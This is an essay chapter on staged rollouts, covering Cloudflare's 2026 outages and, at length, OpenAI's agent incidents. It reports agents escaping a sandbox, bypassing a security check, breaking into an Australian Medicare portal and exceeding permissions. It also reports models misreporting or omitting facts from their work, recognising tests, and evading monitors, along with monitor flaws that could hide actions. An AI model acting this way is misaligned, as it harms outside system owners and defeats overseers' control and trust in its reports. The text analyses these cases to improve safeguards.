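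The work caused an outage of its own. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe how engineers replaced a risky manual task with an automatic one. The new program was supposed to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Because of a mistake in its query, it received a list of all customers' blocks, including those still wanted, and began deleting them. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the failure.

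The program worked through the list gradually and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. At that rate it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. Its slow pace limited the harm, but without a gate it would have continued until someone intervened. Cloudflare now plans an automatic stop for deletions that are too fast or too numerous. A limit of 50 blocks would have stopped this program in just over two minutes.

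The rollback was slow because the program had left customers in different states. Many had lost only their connection and could restore it themselves. Others had also lost the settings that linked their addresses to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send those settings to every machine again. The last customers recovered just over five hours after the first failures, according to the report's timeline (its text gives six hours and seven minutes). Cloudflare was building a system that could quickly restore a saved copy of the settings, but it was not yet in use.

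Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported on 1 May that the programme was complete, about a month after the original target. Its main product is Snapstone, a tool that packages configuration changes, releases them in stages and reverses them automatically if measures of network health worsen. Teams can use it for a data file, like the one in November, or a switch, like the one in December. Knight's response to an accident in 2011 was narrower. It lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading, and fixed that problem without reviewing its other controls.

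Cloudflare also says its systems now keep the last good configuration where possible, and that it has set up backup access to 18 key services. More than 200 staff practised using the emergency routes on 7 April. New coding rules forbid the shortcut that caused the November crash. An AI reviewer checks all code against these rules and requests a human review if it finds a violation. Cloudflare does not report how many violations the reviewer misses.

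Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both global outages. That is plausible, because the programme deals with their causes at several points, and a fix at any one of those points might have been enough. But this is the company's own assessment, and the company says only that "in most cases" internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, without listing the exceptions. Cloudflare has also divided some services, such as the one that runs customers' programs, into separate copies for different groups of customers, and is still extending this to other services.

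Problems since then have been smaller. Tech Times reports that a hardware fault in Dallas caused errors for about 20 minutes on 6 June 2026. Faulty security certificates also blocked some visitors to some websites twice within a week. The second certificate failure suggests that the first repair was incomplete. Neither the hardware fault nor the certificate problem spread across the network.

In mid-August, Cloudflare's list of post-mortems still showed nothing newer than the announcement that Code Orange was complete. This is weak evidence that Code Orange worked, partly because the list omits the February outage. Before November 2025, Cloudflare had gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic. At a rate of one every six years, it would have about a 95% chance of getting from May to mid-August without another, even if Code Orange had achieved nothing.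 Cloudflare could provide better evidence by deliberately releasing a malformed file to a small test group and publishing how far it spread and how long the automatic rollback took.

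## Limited access and the reach of autonomous agents

Knight and Cloudflare caused damage by changing their own machines. An AI agent can also act on other people's machines, even when only a few staff have access to it. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into an Australian government website. Nobody outside the company had access to the agent, so anyone who measured the risk by counting users would have missed it.

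### Few users, long reach

The harm formula given earlier multiplies a fault rate by the traffic in a stage. This works well for a chatbot, where a bad answer mostly affects the person who asked, but less well for an agent, because the damage from one task depends on what the agent can reach.

Suppose a shop has an agent that mistakenly e-mails all 200,000 customers in one task out of 100,000. If 500 employees each give it 20 tasks a day, this happens about every ten days. If only five employees use it, it happens about every 1,000 days. Limiting access to five employees makes the mistake a hundred times rarer, but each mistake still reaches 200,000 people. To reduce the number of people it reaches, the shop has to restrict the agent's address list.

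The number of users is also a poor measure of exposure when agents work for a long time. Suppose each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing a boundary the operator has set. Over 20 tasks, a chatbot that takes one action per task has a 0.02% chance of crossing a boundary at least once, while an agent that takes 5,000 actions per task has a 63% chance. Operators of such agents should therefore count actions or hours of work as well as users.

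### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw behaviour that its tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

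One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to publish on GitHub. The model spent about an hour escaping its sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside, then published the results. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other entrants had already seen them. Six later record entries cite the results, including one by a model from Anthropic.

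The leak did no obvious harm, and the other entrants benefited from it. But the limited stage had not kept the model's work inside the company, and OpenAI could not undo the publication by withdrawing the post.

In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, it found a way past the check. It openly described what it was doing, both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the outcome. A safeguard that judges one action at a time can therefore miss the problem.

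OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited internal access and had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks before its report.

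This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no counts. The replay was also not an independent check, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had prompted them. The severity ratings are debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, and the command did nothing because it timed out. Before widening access, an operator should also ask what that command would have done on a machine other people relied on.

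A finding of no serious evasion is also only as convincing as the monitoring behind it. In October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these flaws to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified this.

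### The Medicare portal

When OpenAI published its July account, it did not yet know about the Australian break-in a month earlier. During an internal evaluation, the company had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read internal files and created a small test file on the server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

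The dates below come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of government e-mails and texts released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early 19 June in Canberra) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing past runs | 54 |
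| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the e-mail | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 89 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |

A stage can end before its operator learns what happened in it. A 30-day stage that began on 18 June would have ended with no known incidents, and the operator could have started the next stage with more agents. Suppose a company runs 100 such tasks a day, and one in 1,000 breaks into somebody's system. If the company takes 54 days to find the first break-in, about five more will have happened in that time.

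The later delays left the portal's owner unaware of its weakness, though they did not affect what OpenAI knew. OpenAI told Australia that it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then wrote to a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked daily. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable. He also said that investigators would examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

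This agent lacked safeguards that OpenAI's public models had. OpenAI called the work an evaluation, but the agent was working on the live internet, so it exposed outsiders to the same kind of harm as live use. Developers may consider lighter protection reasonable for an internal test because few people are involved, but that reasoning doesn't hold when the agent can harm people outside the test.

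*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that, besides the Medicare case, OpenAI was in September reviewing incidents on US government sites. In one, agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere online without being told to. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

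OpenAI's detection had improved by 20 September, when an agent in training that should have been offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, about 5,000 times faster than OpenAI had found the Medicare breach. But the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours, more than twice as long as the earlier model had needed to get out of its sandbox. Because a fast agent can act within such a delay, its monitor has to be able to stop the run automatically.

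### GPT-6 Astra: stages by group and by function

OpenAI applied some of these lessons to GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards. Before internal use, a model must now also pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

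OpenAI staged the release of Astra by user group and by function. Astra went first to selected organisations and then, "over the coming days", to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first it was open for defensive security work such as reviewing code, while OpenAI blocked the creation of working attacks (Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). A small group of testers would get the advanced security functions first, followed by vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

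The group-by-group stages were probably too short to reveal much beyond obvious faults. The wait still annoyed customers, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that chief executive Sam Altman apologised for it. The limit on functions should do more to contain harm, because it still applies once millions of people have access.

That limit depends on safeguards, because the model itself still has the skills. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten such attempts were independent, someone would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Other layers, such as software that screens conversations and stricter rules for risky accounts, should lower that chance.

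OpenAI also monitors all external work in which Astra uses tools, and the monitor can stop a task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then be asked to review the action before Astra continues. Tasks that come through the developer interface stop without this review. The review helps with false alarms, but it leaves the decision to a user who wants the task finished and may not know whose system the agent has reached.

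The evidence on Astra's own behaviour is mixed, and a good result in one kind of test evidently does not guarantee a good result in another. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test in which a model facing very hard tasks could cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. (The launch post gives 48% for Sol in what appears to be the same test.) But the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint.

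### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's planned successor, before it reached any outside users, because it sometimes exceeded its permissions and misreported its work. This was safer than releasing it to a small group first, since even one user's agent could have acted on other people's systems.

Mint also reports a reason such faults may recur. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers want an agent that keeps trying, but persistence also led the long-running model to leave its sandbox.

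OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that it was available at launch to several kinds of paying customer and to developers, with tighter limits on risky security requests. This time, restricting what the model could be used for mattered more than restricting which groups had access.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. It may have found the new fault milder, or may have given more weight to improvements elsewhere. Outsiders would need to know the pass mark for each release to tell whether the standard had changed.

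### Behaviour under observation

A gate of this kind relies on tests, and the results are misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that it reduces hidden misbehaviour.

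Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r when it does not recognise a test and never does so when it does. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the measured rate is

r × (1 − a).

The tests measure 98% of the true rate when a is 2%, and 79% when a is 20.6%. The measured rate therefore falls by 19% during training, even though the model has not improved. This error is modest compared with the uncertainties in most gates.

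The error is much larger if the model recognises the tests that matter most. Tests for serious misconduct often contain an unlikely temptation, such as an unguarded password beside an impossible task. If the model recognises 95% of those tests, the measured rate is a twentieth of the true rate, even if it recognises a far smaller share of all tests.

A model can remark that a situation looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway, so the rise to 20.6% does not show that the model was plotting against its developers, or that a fifth of its good behaviour was an act. The figure also comes from one experimental run, so it is not an estimate for other models. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers who rely on its written reasoning will miss those cases. thezvi believes that GPT-6 Astra already did this, and quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra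 showed more signs of awareness.

This problem is smaller in early stages of live use than in laboratory tests, because the agent is doing real work. But the agent can sometimes tell an early stage from later ones, for example by its warnings, approval requests or instructions. If the agent behaves well because of these signs, its record does not show how it will behave at a stage without them.

An operator can test whether agents behave differently when they see signs of monitoring. To do this, it monitors every task but hides those signs in a random half. If agents exceed their permissions in 1% of tasks with the signs and 2% without, about 2,300 tasks in each half would usually reveal the difference. The comparison would not detect a model that assumes it is always watched, though such a model may keep behaving well for as long as it assumes this.

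If the monitors report nothing during a rollout stage, that is weaker evidence that the model is behaving safely for Astra than it would have been for Sol. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning less useful for detecting misconduct than Sol's, and when it instructed Astra to evade the monitors in sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes succeeded. These tests don't measure how often Astra would do so without being told to.

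### What gradual release can and cannot teach

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It therefore recommends that developers begin with limited access, monitor the model closely, pause when something goes wrong and use the failures to build better tests before expanding access. Its main example is the long-running model. Another year of laboratory work might not have revealed that model's behaviour, because the tests covered shorter tasks.

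This is a good reason to expect surprises in live use, but a weaker reason to think early stages will be safe, since OpenAI's staff discovered the problem only after the model had acted outside its sandbox. The argument also depends on fast detection, which OpenAI did not have in June.

Critics doubt that the lessons will last. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models advance, so a new model that only matched its predecessor's scores would mean the developer is losing ground. The same reasoning applies to rollout stages. A model may have a clean record because it respects a boundary or because it cannot get past it, and the record is the same either way. Only respect for the boundary would still offer protection with a more capable model. OpenAI's earlier models had not escaped the sandbox in the contest task, but the company says they were less persistent and failed to find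 a way out. Their record was therefore weak evidence of how the next model would behave.

Reducing supervision causes a similar difficulty. As with the FAA's SMART tool and its reviewers, an agent's clean record under human approval is little evidence of how it will behave when it acts alone.

Critics also worry about how far a developer will rely on limited access as a barrier. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* interprets OpenAI's policy as allowing the company to keep using a model internally even if it knows the model is misaligned, as long as it restricts the environment and the users. The commenter considers this risky but plausibly workable. The Medicare case suggests that restricting the environment matters more than restricting the users.

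The two sides disagree more about the next model than about past releases. Gradual release has exposed real faults, and developers can turn these into tests that later models must pass. But each large increase in ability or freedom calls for a new first stage, which the operator should design on the assumption that the new model will attempt things the old one could not do.

### Staging by permission

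An operator can limit what one agent can do by granting its permissions in steps. At first the agent only reads. Later it takes actions that the operator can reverse, and finally irreversible ones that a person approves. The table shows these steps for an agent that manages a charity's donor records.

| Permission | What the agent may do | What to check before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read records on listed systems | Whether it tried to reach anything else |
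| Reversible actions | Edit records while the charity keeps the old copies | How often staff undo its edits, and whether undoing works |
| Irreversible actions with approval | Send letters, move money or delete records after a person agrees | How often people refuse, and whether the agent described each action correctly |

Even the first level needs enforcement from outside the model, because an instruction to read only is not enough. OpenAI asked its agent only to research medical spending, which sounds like reading, but the agent still created a file on a government server. The charity should therefore give its agent an account that cannot change anything and a network connection that reaches only the listed systems.

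Whether an action can be undone depends on other people as well as the software. OpenAI could withdraw the contest results, but the other entrants would still remember them. Publishing, e-mailing and sharing a password all belong in the last row, even when the program has a delete button. An operator can move some actions up a row by adding a delay. If the charity holds every outgoing letter for a day, staff can cancel a bad one before it goes out.

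The operator can use a clean record to expand the range of reversible actions the agent may take. If the agent makes 3,000 edits and staff check them all without finding a mistake, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1 in 1,000. That may be good enough for edits that take a minute to undo, but not for bank transfers, where the same rate would allow ten wrong payments in 10,000. The charity should therefore keep requiring a person's approval for transfers, at least above a certain amount.

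Approval works only if the approver knows what the agent is about to do. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults included inaccurate accounts of its own actions, so an approver who sees only the agent's summary could be deciding on false information. The software that will carry out the action should generate the request and show the recipient, the amount and the number of records affected. It should also show the earlier steps, because a harmless-looking action can complete a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole.

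OpenAI took a blunt version of this approach after the September incident. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and on 1 October resumed training its most advanced models without internet access. An agent that cannot get online cannot break into a health portal, no matter how many people use the agent. But it also cannot practise on the live web, and the saved copies of websites that developers can give it will not show how it behaves when a real site refuses it access.
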